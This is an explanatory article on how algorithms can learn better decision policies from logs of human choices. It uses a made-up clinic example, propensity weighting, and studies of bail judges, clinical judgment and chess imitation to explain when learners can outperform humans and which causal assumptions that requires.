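# Learning from logged human decisions: how an algorithm can make better choices than the person who produced the data

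## What does a log of human decisions contain, and what is missing from it?

Counterfactual off-policy learning is a family of statistical methods for improving decisions using only records of someone else's past decisions. A hospital records its patients, the treatments its doctors chose and how the patients fared. A court records defendants, bail rulings and missed court dates, and a bank records applicants, loans and repayments. The methods use such records to estimate what would have happened under a different way of deciding, and to search for one that would have done better than the humans did, before anyone tries it on a real patient or defendant. They are "counterfactual" because they estimate what would have happened, and "off-policy" because one decision-maker produced the data while the conclusions concern another.

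Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from the rewards its actions bring. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee divide the field by where the learner's experience comes from in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In online learning, the program takes actions itself and observes the results. In off-policy learning, it has only data generated by another decision-maker's behaviour.

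### The log

The log is a list of triples (X, A, Y). X is what was recorded about the case, A is the action the human took, and Y is the outcome, with higher numbers for better results. The example throughout is a made-up clinic with a log of 1,000 patients. For each patient, X is the severity of the illness (mild or severe), A is whether the doctors treated the patient, and Y is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not.

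| | Untreated: recovered | Treated: recovered | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (600) | 384 of 480 (0.80) | 84 of 120 (0.70) | 0.20 |
| Severe (400) | 60 of 200 (0.30) | 120 of 200 (0.60) | 0.50 |
| All (1,000) | 444 of 680 (0.653) | 204 of 320 (0.638) | 0.32 |

A policy is a rule that gives, for each case, an action or a probability for each action. "Treat severe patients and nobody else" is a policy. The way the clinic's doctors made decisions is also a policy, even if none of them could have written it down. Their policy is the human policy, h, which technical papers call the logging policy or behaviour policy. The probability that the human takes action a in a case with record x is the propensity, h(a|x). In the clinic, the propensity of treatment is 0.2 for mild patients and 0.5 for severe ones.

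A treatment can have a propensity of 0.5 even if no doctor chose at random. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) addresses the same problem in advertising systems that may involve no randomness, and handles it by pooling data over time. If a system always shows one ad on the first day and always shows another on the second, and both days bring the same mix of visitors, the pooled data look as if the system picked at random. Two doctors with fixed, opposite habits who work alternate shifts would produce the same effect if they saw the same mix of patients.

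The value of a policy, V(π), is the average outcome if policy π made all the decisions. For the doctors' own policy this takes no theory at all: 648 of the 1,000 patients recovered, so V(h) = 0.648. For any other policy the calculation needs μ(x,a), the mean outcome of action a in cases with record x:

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x,a)

P(x) is the share of cases with record x. The formula averages over the actions the policy would take in each kind of case, then over the kinds of case. If the recovery rates in the table are the right values of μ, treating only severe patients has a value of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.72. That is 72 more recoveries per thousand patients from the same treatment.

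The figure of 0.80 comes from the 480 mild patients whom the doctors did not treat, but the calculation applies it to the 120 whom they treated. This is an assumption, because nobody saw how those 120 would have done without treatment.

### One outcome per case

Statisticians write Y(a) for a potential outcome: the outcome a case would have had under action a, whether or not anyone took that action. Each patient in the clinic has two of them, and the log shows one. For four of the patients it might look like this:

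| Severity | Action | Y(untreated) | Y(treated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Untreated | 1 | ? |
| Mild | Treated | ? | 1 |
| Severe | Untreated | 0 | ? |
| Severe | Treated | ? | 1 |

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) had described it as, in a sense, a missing data problem. The thousand patients have 2,000 potential outcomes in total, and the doctors' choices determined which 1,000 the log contains.

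Sometimes we can come close to observing both potential outcomes. Holland's example is a light switch. Most people would accept that flicking it on and then off shows them both outcomes, because they assume the room stays the same between flicks. But a fourth grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot then spend that same year on the old one, and patients are mostly in the same position. The remaining option, which Holland calls the statistical solution, is to estimate averages instead of individual effects. Some people can supply the average of Y(treated) and other people the average of Y(untreated).

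Choosing between policies by their value doesn't require knowing how treatment affects each patient, because a policy's value is an average. Suppose the true recovery rates for severe patients are 0.30 without treatment and 0.60 with it. The treatment might rescue 30 patients in every 100 and harm nobody, or it might rescue 60 and prevent the recovery of another 30 who would have recovered without it. Neither the log nor a randomised trial that gave each patient one action and recorded the same things would be enough to determine which is true. A policy that treats all severe patients has the same value in both cases.

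Writing Y(a) for a single patient assumes that the patient's outcome depends on that patient's treatment and not on other patients' treatments. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that this assumption could fail when the people under study compete for resources, as they would if treating one patient used up the last bed.

The missing outcomes also distinguish this problem from ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. We can use the label "cat" on a photograph to grade any answer a program gives, but a log contains the outcome of only the action that somebody took. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the record of a visit to Yahoo's front page, which contains information about the user, the article displayed, and whether the user clicked. If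 a new algorithm would have displayed a different article, the record doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on it.

### Why the raw recovery rates mislead

Comparing the recovery rates in the bottom row of the clinic's table can be misleading. Treated patients recovered at a rate of 0.638 and untreated patients at 0.653, which makes treatment look useless or slightly harmful.

Using the recovery rates for each severity, treating everybody would give an overall rate of 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.66, and treating nobody would give 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. Treatment therefore raises recovery by six percentage points on average. The raw comparison has the wrong sign because the doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe patients, who were less likely to recover with or without it. Severe patients make up 200 of the 320 treated, but only 200 of the 680 untreated.

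This happens with real data too. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) recounts a comparison from the 1980s of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly used the less invasive procedure on small stones, which are easier to cure.

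In the kidney data, surgery had the higher success rate for both sizes of stone, so on those numbers the same recommendation suits every patient. In the clinic, however, treatment helps severe patients and hurts mild ones. Someone who correctly concluded that treatment helps by six points on average would still only know to treat everybody, which gives an average outcome of 0.66, while treating only the severe patients would give 0.72.

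Splitting the patients by severity worked because severity was in the log. In another example, Bottou and colleagues found that the second ad on a Bing search page got more clicks when the system rated the top ad as attractive (7.5% versus 6.2%). When they split the pages by the system's rating of the second ad, the comparison reversed in both groups. They thought the most likely explanation was that people making commercial searches click more on every ad. They also warned that another variable, which nobody had thought to split by, might reverse the conclusion again. In a log of human decisions, the obvious candidate for such a variable is whatever the doctor noticed but did not write down.

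### Where the methods come from

Survey statisticians met a version of this problem early. If a survey interviews one in five small firms and one in two large ones, a plain average of the answers gives large firms too much influence. The standard correction, which goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952) in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, is to weight each unit by the inverse of its probability of being in the sample. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the result mattered because it showed that estimates can be unbiased even with unequal probabilities, provided the statistician knows them and none is zero. Intuitively, a unit's weight is the number of units in the population that it represents, a reading that Strief and Meeden mention in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*.

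The clinic's log can be read the same way, as an unintended survey of potential outcomes. Each mild patient had a one in five chance of treatment, so each treated mild patient stands for five mild patients. The 84 recoveries among the treated then count as 420 out of 600, which gives an estimated recovery rate of 0.70 if every mild patient were treated.

Rosenbaum and Rubin made this probability central to medical and social research without randomisation. They defined the propensity score as the probability of treatment given the recorded facts about a person, and proved that adjusting for that one number is enough to remove the bias due to all of those facts. They also pointed out that experimenters know the propensity score in a randomised trial because they set it, but outside trials it is almost always unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from the data.

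From about 2008, web companies took up the problem for commercial reasons. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) came out of Yahoo, where trying a new way of placing ads on live traffic could lose money, and the expected cost grew with each additional candidate. The company already had huge logs of clicks under its existing systems, so it made sense to test new policies on those. The paper shows that this can be impossible when the old system chose ads according to the page, and gives a method for when it did not. Strehl and colleagues then addressed logs where the choice did depend on the case and nobody had recorded the probabilities. Li and colleagues checked offline estimates for Yahoo's front page against live tests and found them accurate, although their method relied on a log of randomly chosen articles.

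Medical statisticians had been working on nearly the same problem in their research on dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for choosing a treatment from a patient's current condition and history. Their research often relies on existing records because experimenting on patients raises ethical concerns. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014) point out the connection in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*.

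Advertising data are easier to learn from than a doctor's files because the ad system is a program, so its owner can randomise its choices and record the probability, or propensity, of each one. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses banner ads in which products were placed in random positions, at little cost, and the propensity of every banner can be computed. Hospital logs don't record propensities, and doctors don't choose treatments at random.

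### Imitating, evaluating and improving

The simplest way to use a log is to copy the human. *DexDICE* (2026) defines imitation learning as recovering an expert's policy from demonstrations without a reward signal. The basic method, behaviour cloning, picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. It uses X and A but not Y, so swapping recoveries and failures throughout the log would not change the resulting policy. A perfect clone of the clinic's doctors treats 20% of mild patients and 50% of severe ones, and its value is 0.648, the same as theirs.

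For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour cloning as a baseline that cannot easily improve on the policy that produced the data. It still recommends running the clone first, because if a more elaborate method fails to beat it, the log may contain too little information.

A model that only imitates logged decisions cannot easily outperform the people who made them, but it is possible. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model purely to imitate the moves in records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. It did so through low-temperature sampling, which means picking the model's most probable move more often than the players did. If different players make different mistakes, the most common move tends to be a sound one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states this condition explicitly as a requirement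 that the errors be uncorrelated.

Suppose the clone in the clinic example always takes the doctors' more common action. It stops treating mild patients, which is an improvement. The doctors split evenly on severe patients, so the clone has no majority to follow and still treats half of them. Its value rises to 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.66. But the procedure doesn't use data on who recovered, so if the doctors had treated most mild patients, the clone would have treated all of them and done worse.

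Off-policy evaluation does use the outcomes. The task is to estimate V(π), the value of a proposed policy π, from the log that h produced. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, stress that this is a question about the past, namely what would have happened if π had made the decisions when the data was collected. The answer predicts future results only if the same kinds of cases occur and respond to each action in the same way. If next winter's patients are sicker, 0.72 is the wrong forecast even if it was the right answer for this log.

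Off-policy learning looks for a good policy when nobody has proposed one. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the algorithm has a fixed log, cannot interact further with the environment, and is scored by its regret, which is how far the value of its chosen policy falls short of the value of the best policy in some class. In the clinic, the class of policies that always give the same action for the same severity has four members.

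| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Treat only mild patients | 0.54 |
| Treat nobody | 0.60 |
| The doctors' own policy, for comparison | 0.648 |
| Treat everybody | 0.66 |
| Treat only severe patients | 0.72 |

Learning here means estimating the value of each of the four policies and keeping the one with the highest estimate. Agarwal and Kakade note that this method would in principle work for any class of policies, but in practice the class soon becomes too large. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient allow about a million different records, far more than the clinic has patients, and the number of possible policies is two raised to the power of that number. With so many policies, some will have high estimates through luck alone.

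## Where can an advantage over the human come from?

The clinic's best policy was to treat only severe patients, and a learner could find it because the logs included severity. Doctors usually notice more than they write down, so a learner often has less information about each case than the doctor had. It may still make better decisions on average if the doctor lost more in other ways than they gained from the extra information.

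### Average behaviour and private information

Let U be everything the human saw that the log omits. Write h(a|x,u) for the probability that the human takes action a in a case with record x and hidden facts u, and μ(x,u,a) for the mean outcome of that action in such a case. Because X and U together cover everything relevant that the human reacted to, any variation left in the choice is like a coin flip. The human's value is then

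V(h) = E[Σₐ h(a|X,U) μ(X,U,a)]

where E is the average over all cases. Now take only the cases with one particular record x. Let h̄(a|x) be the average of h over the hidden facts in that group, which is just the propensity. Let μ̄(x,a) be the average of μ, meaning the average outcome if the whole group got action a. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to be high in the same cases. Applying this to each action gives

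V(h) = E[Σₐ h̄(a|X) μ̄(X,a)] + E[Σₐ Cov(h(a|X,U), μ(X,U,a) | X)]

The sum with the bars is what the human's average behaviour earns, and also what a clone would earn if it saw only the record and took each action as often as the human did. The covariance sum is what private information adds. It is positive if the human tends to choose an action in the cases where that action works well, zero if the human ignores U, and negative if the human reacts to U in the wrong direction.

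The best policy that uses only X takes the action with the highest μ̄ for every record. It beats the human exactly when

E[maxₐ μ̄(X,a) − Σₐ h̄(a|X) μ̄(X,a)] > E[Σₐ Cov(h(a|X,U), μ(X,U,a) | X)]

In words, the loss from the human's average behaviour has to exceed the gain from private information.

Suppose nobody at the clinic had recorded severity. Every patient then has the same record, and U is severity. The doctors treated 32% of patients, so their average behaviour has a value of 0.32 × 0.66 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.619. The doctors' actual value was 0.648, so private information added 0.029. With only two actions, this term is the covariance between the probability of treatment and the effect of treatment. The doctors treated severe patients 30 percentage points more often than mild ones, and the effect of treatment is 0.40 higher for severe patients (+0.30 against −0.10). With 60% of patients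 mild and 40% severe, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, which is again 0.029.

| Policy when severity is unrecorded | Value |
|---|---|
| Always take the doctors' more common action (treat nobody) | 0.600 |
| Treat a random 32% | 0.619 |
| The doctors, who can see severity | 0.648 |
| Treat everybody | 0.660 |

Treating everybody leads to about one more recovery per hundred patients than the doctors achieved, even though it ignores severity, the most important fact about each patient. The doctors' choices depended on severity, but only weakly. If they had treated 10% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones, their value would have been 0.69, and no policy without access to severity could have matched them.

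The table shows what is possible, but a learner with this log would probably not find it. The log omits severity, so the learner has only the raw recovery rates, which favour treating nobody, a worse policy than the doctors' own.

*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) gives a small example in which the human's only advantage is private information. Each case has one recorded fact and one hidden fact, each set by a fair coin flip. When the recorded fact is 1, the better of two actions is the one that matches the hidden fact. When it is 0, the other action is better, but less is at stake. A human who always matches the hidden fact earns 0.6 on average, while the best policy based on the recorded fact earns 0.4. This human takes both actions equally often whatever the record, so average behaviour earns zero and all of the 0.6 comes from the covariance. If the human misreads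 the hidden fact a share ε of the time, the value drops to 0.6 − 1.2ε, which is below the record-only policy's 0.4 once ε exceeds one in six.

The loss from average behaviour also has two parts. Let m be the action the human takes most often in cases with record x. Then

maxₐ μ̄(x,a) − Σₐ h̄(a|x) μ̄(x,a) = [maxₐ μ̄(x,a) − μ̄(x,m)] + [μ̄(x,m) − Σₐ h̄(a|x) μ̄(x,a)]

The part with the maximum is the loss from systematic mistakes, where the human's usual action is not the best one. The rest is the loss from inconsistency, where the human sometimes departs from the usual action. The loss from inconsistency can be negative, as in the clinic without recorded severity. The doctors there usually withhold treatment, a mistake that loses 0.060, and their departures from it recover 0.019. A learner that only made these doctors more consistent would lower their value to 0.60.

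### Comparing outcomes over many cases

Correcting a systematic mistake requires evidence about outcomes, and one person rarely sees enough of it. Suppose ten doctors share the clinic's patients equally and the recovery rates in the log are the true ones. Each doctor sees 60 mild patients and treats about 12 of them. Treatment lowers a mild patient's chance of recovery from 0.80 to 0.70, but with so few patients, nearly a quarter of the doctors would see their treated mild patients recover more often than their untreated ones. In the pooled log, with 120 treated and 480 untreated mild patients, the chance of this misleading result is between 1% and 2%.

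People also get poor feedback. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives the example of admissions officers who feel vindicated when a student they admitted does well, although the programme may deserve much of the credit. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it badly and get the small tip he predicted. The quality of feedback seems to matter in experiments too. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated a study in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm, and again found little difference. But algorithms did better on three other datasets. Their lead was especially large when participants did not get immediate feedback on their predictions, and judges and doctors usually get such feedback late or sometimes not at all.

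Even experts who notice the right things may combine them badly. Dawes describes research by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But the features they had coded did predict survival when a statistical model used the survival data to weight them.

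### Removing inconsistency

A learner can also improve on people without outcome data, by doing consistently what they do only most of the time. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (2025) quotes Kahneman and colleagues' definition of noise, "undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem", and notes that doctors often disagree with their own earlier diagnosis when they review a case again.

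Psychologists tested this idea decades ago under the name of judgmental bootstrapping. They fitted a simple formula to predict an expert's judgments, then used the formula in place of the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied this method to 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on each patient's 11 scores on a standard personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula predicted the actual diagnoses more accurately than its psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

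When Goldberg fitted each formula to only 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, formulas still beat their psychologists in 72% of comparisons. The gain therefore did not come from testing the formulas on the same ratings they had been fitted to.

Goldberg also derived when this should happen. If Δ is the formula's correlation with the diagnosis minus the psychologist's, then

Δ = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

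Rₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them, so 1 − Rₛ grows as the psychologist becomes less predictable. Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum for predicting them. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive when the psychologist picks up something real that a weighted sum misses. The average values were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The formula fitted to the psychologists' ratings therefore gains about 0.07 from being consistent and loses a little under 0.05 by dropping their more complicated insights. As with the doctors' private information, the formula wins only because the insights it drops were worth less than the consistency it adds.

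The psychologists saw the same 11 scores as the formulas, so they had no private information about the patients. Goldberg's result is therefore good evidence about noise, but it doesn't show how a formula would compare with someone who had met the patient.

Dawes found the same pattern in several other studies, but asked whether the formulas had captured each expert's underlying wisdom or whether almost any consistent formula would do. To find out, Dawes and Corrigan built formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome.

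| Task | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights learned from outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
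| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better in every row. Dawes (1972) had already suggested, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that this might explain why bootstrapping worked. On this reading, the experts contributed by choosing relevant variables and knowing whether each one predicted a higher or lower outcome, but their opinions about how much each variable mattered added little.

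The last column also shows that weights learned from outcomes do not always predict better than a crude rule such as equal weights. The learned weights did clearly better for 861 patients, but worse when predicting the grades of 90 students from ten variables. Dawes's rule of thumb is that learned weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable before they beat equal ones.

Dawes knew of one published study in which bootstrapping failed to beat the human. Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, against 72% for the formulas fitted to their answers. When Goldberg rescaled some very skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they were fitted to. Neither the officers nor the formulas did as well as the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, which classified 80%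 of the firms correctly.

### The predicted judge

The comparison is harder when the human has private information, because a model of the human can't use it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which studies bail decisions in New York City. Judges see defendants in court, but the log does not record how the defendants looked or behaved. Economists commonly assume that people use such information well. If they do, a model of the judges based on the record alone should make worse decisions than the judges.

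The researchers trained a model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, without giving it data on which defendants later missed court. They began with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose behaviour after release they could observe. They then simulated jailing more of this group, starting with those the model rated most likely to be jailed. The next most lenient fifth of judges had jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants, which cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number in the model's order would have cut them by 13.4%.

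Part of this advantage could have come from pooling many judges, whose individual quirks cancel out. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. The researchers concluded that whatever made judges depart from their predicted decisions was noise, not signal.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the comparison supports, because ranking defendants by the predicted decision removes the judges' inconsistency as well as their private information. The judges could have learned something useful from seeing defendants and still have lost more through inconsistency than they gained. The result rules out only private information valuable enough to make up for that inconsistency.

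The model trained to predict the judges' decisions achieved roughly half the improvement of a model trained on the defendants' actual behaviour. Some of this gap seems to come from the judges' systematic mistakes. Among the defendants with the highest predicted risk, the model of the judges gave some a high chance of jail and others a low one. The model used only the record, so the judges must have been responding to recorded facts in a consistent way that did not track risk.

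### Why imitation keeps shared errors

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that outperformed the players they imitated. They prove that exact imitation cannot outperform the best expert if every expert is equally likely to handle any given case. An exact clone of a group takes each action as often as the group does, so its value is the average of the members' values, which cannot exceed the best member's. The improvement has to come from choosing the most common action more often than the group did.

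How much following the majority helps depends on how the errors are distributed. If 11 doctors choose between two treatments and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more doctors makes it worse. We can't tell these two situations apart from the doctors' choices alone, because the records look the same if we swap the names of the treatments. We need the outcomes to tell which treatment the doctors should have preferred.

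A model that imitates people can more easily outperform them when there are many possible actions, because their errors can be spread over many wrong answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* reports an experiment with simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of facts and gave random wrong answers to the rest. A model trained on data from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. Well under half of the experts gave the right answer to a given question, but that answer was still more common than any particular wrong one. When a doctor decides whether to treat a patient, there is only one wrong action, so all errors fall on it.

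The chess results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. With almost all the randomness removed from their choice of moves, the models trained on the two weaker groups reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The moves in its training data varied less in common positions, which the researchers suspect is the reason. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Learning from many players cancels out their random slips, but not the gaps in understanding that they all share.

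Psychologists had noticed this limit long before. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a simulation of their judgments will reproduce it. In his own data, fitting a formula to the judgments did not help once averaging had removed the noise. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the typical individual, but a formula fitted to this average had a slightly lower correlation of 0.33. The best weights for predicting the diagnoses reached 0.46.

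Imitation can avoid an error that most people share if the people who know better handle more of the relevant cases. If a hospital's heart specialist sees most of its heart patients, the most common decision for those patients will be the specialist's, even if every other doctor would get it wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this skill selection. It depends on who produced which part of the log, which a learner cannot check if it sees only cases and actions.

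Later chess models also show how much playing strength a model can miss by imitating people. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800. Playing its most probable legal move each time, it reached a rating of 1837 against a chess engine. Badanin describes it as far weaker than a model of similar size that other researchers had trained on an engine's evaluations of moves, which reached 2895. The two ratings are on different scales, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Similarly, according to *Trust Functions* (2026), language models trained on a weaker model's answers can surpass that model but still trail models trained on correct answers.

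A model that imitates weak play may still have learned a lot about strong play. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied a chess model that predicts what a player of a given rating would do. They picked positions where it predicted a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Whichever rating they set, they could read threats and other features of the board from the model's internal state with nearly the same accuracy. When they retrained only the final layer, using the best moves as targets, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The original model had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so this does not show that weak players' games alone would have been enough. The retraining also required knowing which moves were best, which a record of what people usually play does not contain.

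## What must be true for a log to show what other choices would have done?

The estimate that treating only severe patients would raise the clinic's recovery rate to 0.72 uses the outcomes of some patients in place of the missing outcomes of others. Three assumptions, each of which can fail in an ordinary clinic, justify this substitution: consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap.

### The three assumptions

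Consistency means that the logged outcome is the potential outcome of the logged action: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). This fails when the log records different actions under the same label. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) gives the example of a medicine given at different dosages, which count as different treatments. Suppose the clinic's doctors gave half of the treated severe patients a full dose and half a low dose, and wrote "treated" for both. If 75% recovered on the full dose and 45% on the low one, the recovery rate in the log is 60%. That figure is the right forecast for a new policy only if the new policy leads to the same mix of doses.

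Consistency, as used here, also includes the earlier assumption that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. A new policy can break this assumption by treating more people. Treating all severe patients and nobody else would raise the number treated from 320 to 400. If the clinic has only enough nurses for 320, the recovery rate in the log will be higher than the rate under the new policy.

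Unconfoundedness means that among cases with the same record X, the human's choice A is unrelated to the potential outcomes, Y(1) if treated and Y(0) if untreated. In symbols, this is (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Unconfoundedness can fail for social as well as medical reasons. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) points out that patients with high incomes may both get treatment more easily and follow it more carefully.

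Suppose half of the severe patients in the clinic are frail. The doctors can see this but don't record it, and they mostly avoid treating frail patients.

| Severe patients | Treated: recovered | Untreated: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Robust (200) | 112 of 160 (0.70) | 28 of 40 (0.70) |
| Frail (200) | 8 of 40 (0.20) | 32 of 160 (0.20) |
| All severe (400) | 120 of 200 (0.60) | 60 of 200 (0.30) |

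Treatment makes no difference to either group. But the log contains only the bottom row, where treatment seems to double the recovery rate because the doctors gave it mostly to patients who were already more likely to recover. The bottom row is also identical to the figures for severe patients in the original clinic. If those figures arose in the same way, treating only severe patients has a value of 0.66 instead of 0.72, and treating nobody also has a value of 0.66.

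Overlap means that the human sometimes took, in similar cases, the actions the new policy would take: h(a|x) > 0 whenever π(a|x) > 0. It fails if the clinic's doctors never treat pregnant patients and the new policy would treat some, because the log then has no treated pregnant patients whose outcomes could be used to estimate what would happen to the others. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also mentions a philosophical difficulty. If nobody would ever give a patient the treatment, it is hard to say what "the outcome this patient would have had with it" means.

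### From the assumptions to the value of a policy

Let π be a policy whose choices depend only on the record X and possibly a coin flip. We can derive its value in four steps.

1. V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a|X) Y(a)]. The policy gives a case action a with probability π(a|X), and the outcome is then Y(a). This step uses consistency, including the part about other patients, because a new policy changes many patients' treatment at once.
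2. E[Σₐ π(a|X) Y(a)] = E[Σₐ π(a|X) μ(X,a)], where μ(x,a) = E[Y(a) | X = x]. This only averages the potential outcomes within each record, so it needs no further assumption.
3. E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a]. By unconfoundedness, the patients who received action a are representative of everyone with the same record. Overlap guarantees that there are such patients.
4. E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a] = E[Y | X = x, A = a]. This is consistency again, since the outcome in the log for these patients is Y(a).

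The right-hand side of step 4 contains only quantities in the log. Steps 3 and 4 together let us calculate μ(x,a) as an average from the log, and step 2 turns those averages into V(π).

Imbens (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects under Exogeneity*, uses the same argument for the average effect of a treatment. He notes that step 3 needs only the averages to match, which is a weaker assumption than full independence, but that in practice a convincing case for the weaker assumption is usually an equally good case for the stronger one.

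The same value can also come from reweighting the outcomes:

V(π) = E[(π(A|X) / h(A|X)) Y]

The ratio is the importance weight, the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the human's. To prove the formula, take the cases with record x. The human chooses action a in a share h(a|x) of them, so the average weighted outcome is

Σₐ h(a|x) × (π(a|x) / h(a|x)) × E[Y | X = x, A = a] = Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x,a)

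The two copies of h cancel, and steps 3 and 4 replace the average in the log with μ. Both sums run only over actions the human sometimes takes, since the others never appear in the log. Under overlap, the missing actions all have π(a|x) = 0, so leaving them out doesn't change the sums. Averaging over X then gives V(π).

For the policy of treating only severe patients, each untreated mild patient in the clinic has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each treated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Everyone else has a weight of zero. The 384 recoveries in the first group count as 480, and the 120 in the second count as 240. The total is 720 recoveries per thousand patients, or 0.72, as before.

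### Two worlds with the same log

The proof requires overlap only for actions the new policy takes. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines the requirement the same way. To evaluate a policy of treating only severe patients, we need some untreated mild patients and some treated severe ones, but not the 120 treated mild patients.

Some policies therefore need much more overlap in the log than others. *Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use* (2026) notes that policies that give everybody the same treatment are especially vulnerable to poor overlap, because they ignore how likely each patient was to receive it. At the other extreme, some policies only shift the human's odds of choosing a treatment. Doubling the odds of treatment would raise the clinic's propensity from 0.2 to 0.33 for mild patients and from 0.5 to 0.67 for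 severe ones. A group with a propensity of zero would stay at zero, so *Incremental Causal Effect for Time to Treatment Initialization* (2024) can treat overlap as always satisfied for such policies.

Without overlap, the log may not show which policy is best. Suppose the clinic's doctors never treat mild patients, and everything else about the clinic is unchanged. Treated mild patients would recover at a rate of 0.70 in World 1 and 0.95 in World 2.

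| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated (in the log) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mild, treated (never in the log) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Severe, untreated (in the log) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Severe, treated (in the log) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Value of treating only severe patients | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Value of treating everybody | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The worlds differ only in a number that never affects the log, so they produce the same log however many patients the clinic sees. In World 1, the best policy is to treat only severe patients, while in World 2 it is to treat everybody. A learner that always picks the severe-only policy loses 0.09 in World 2, and one that always picks treating everybody loses 0.06 in World 1.

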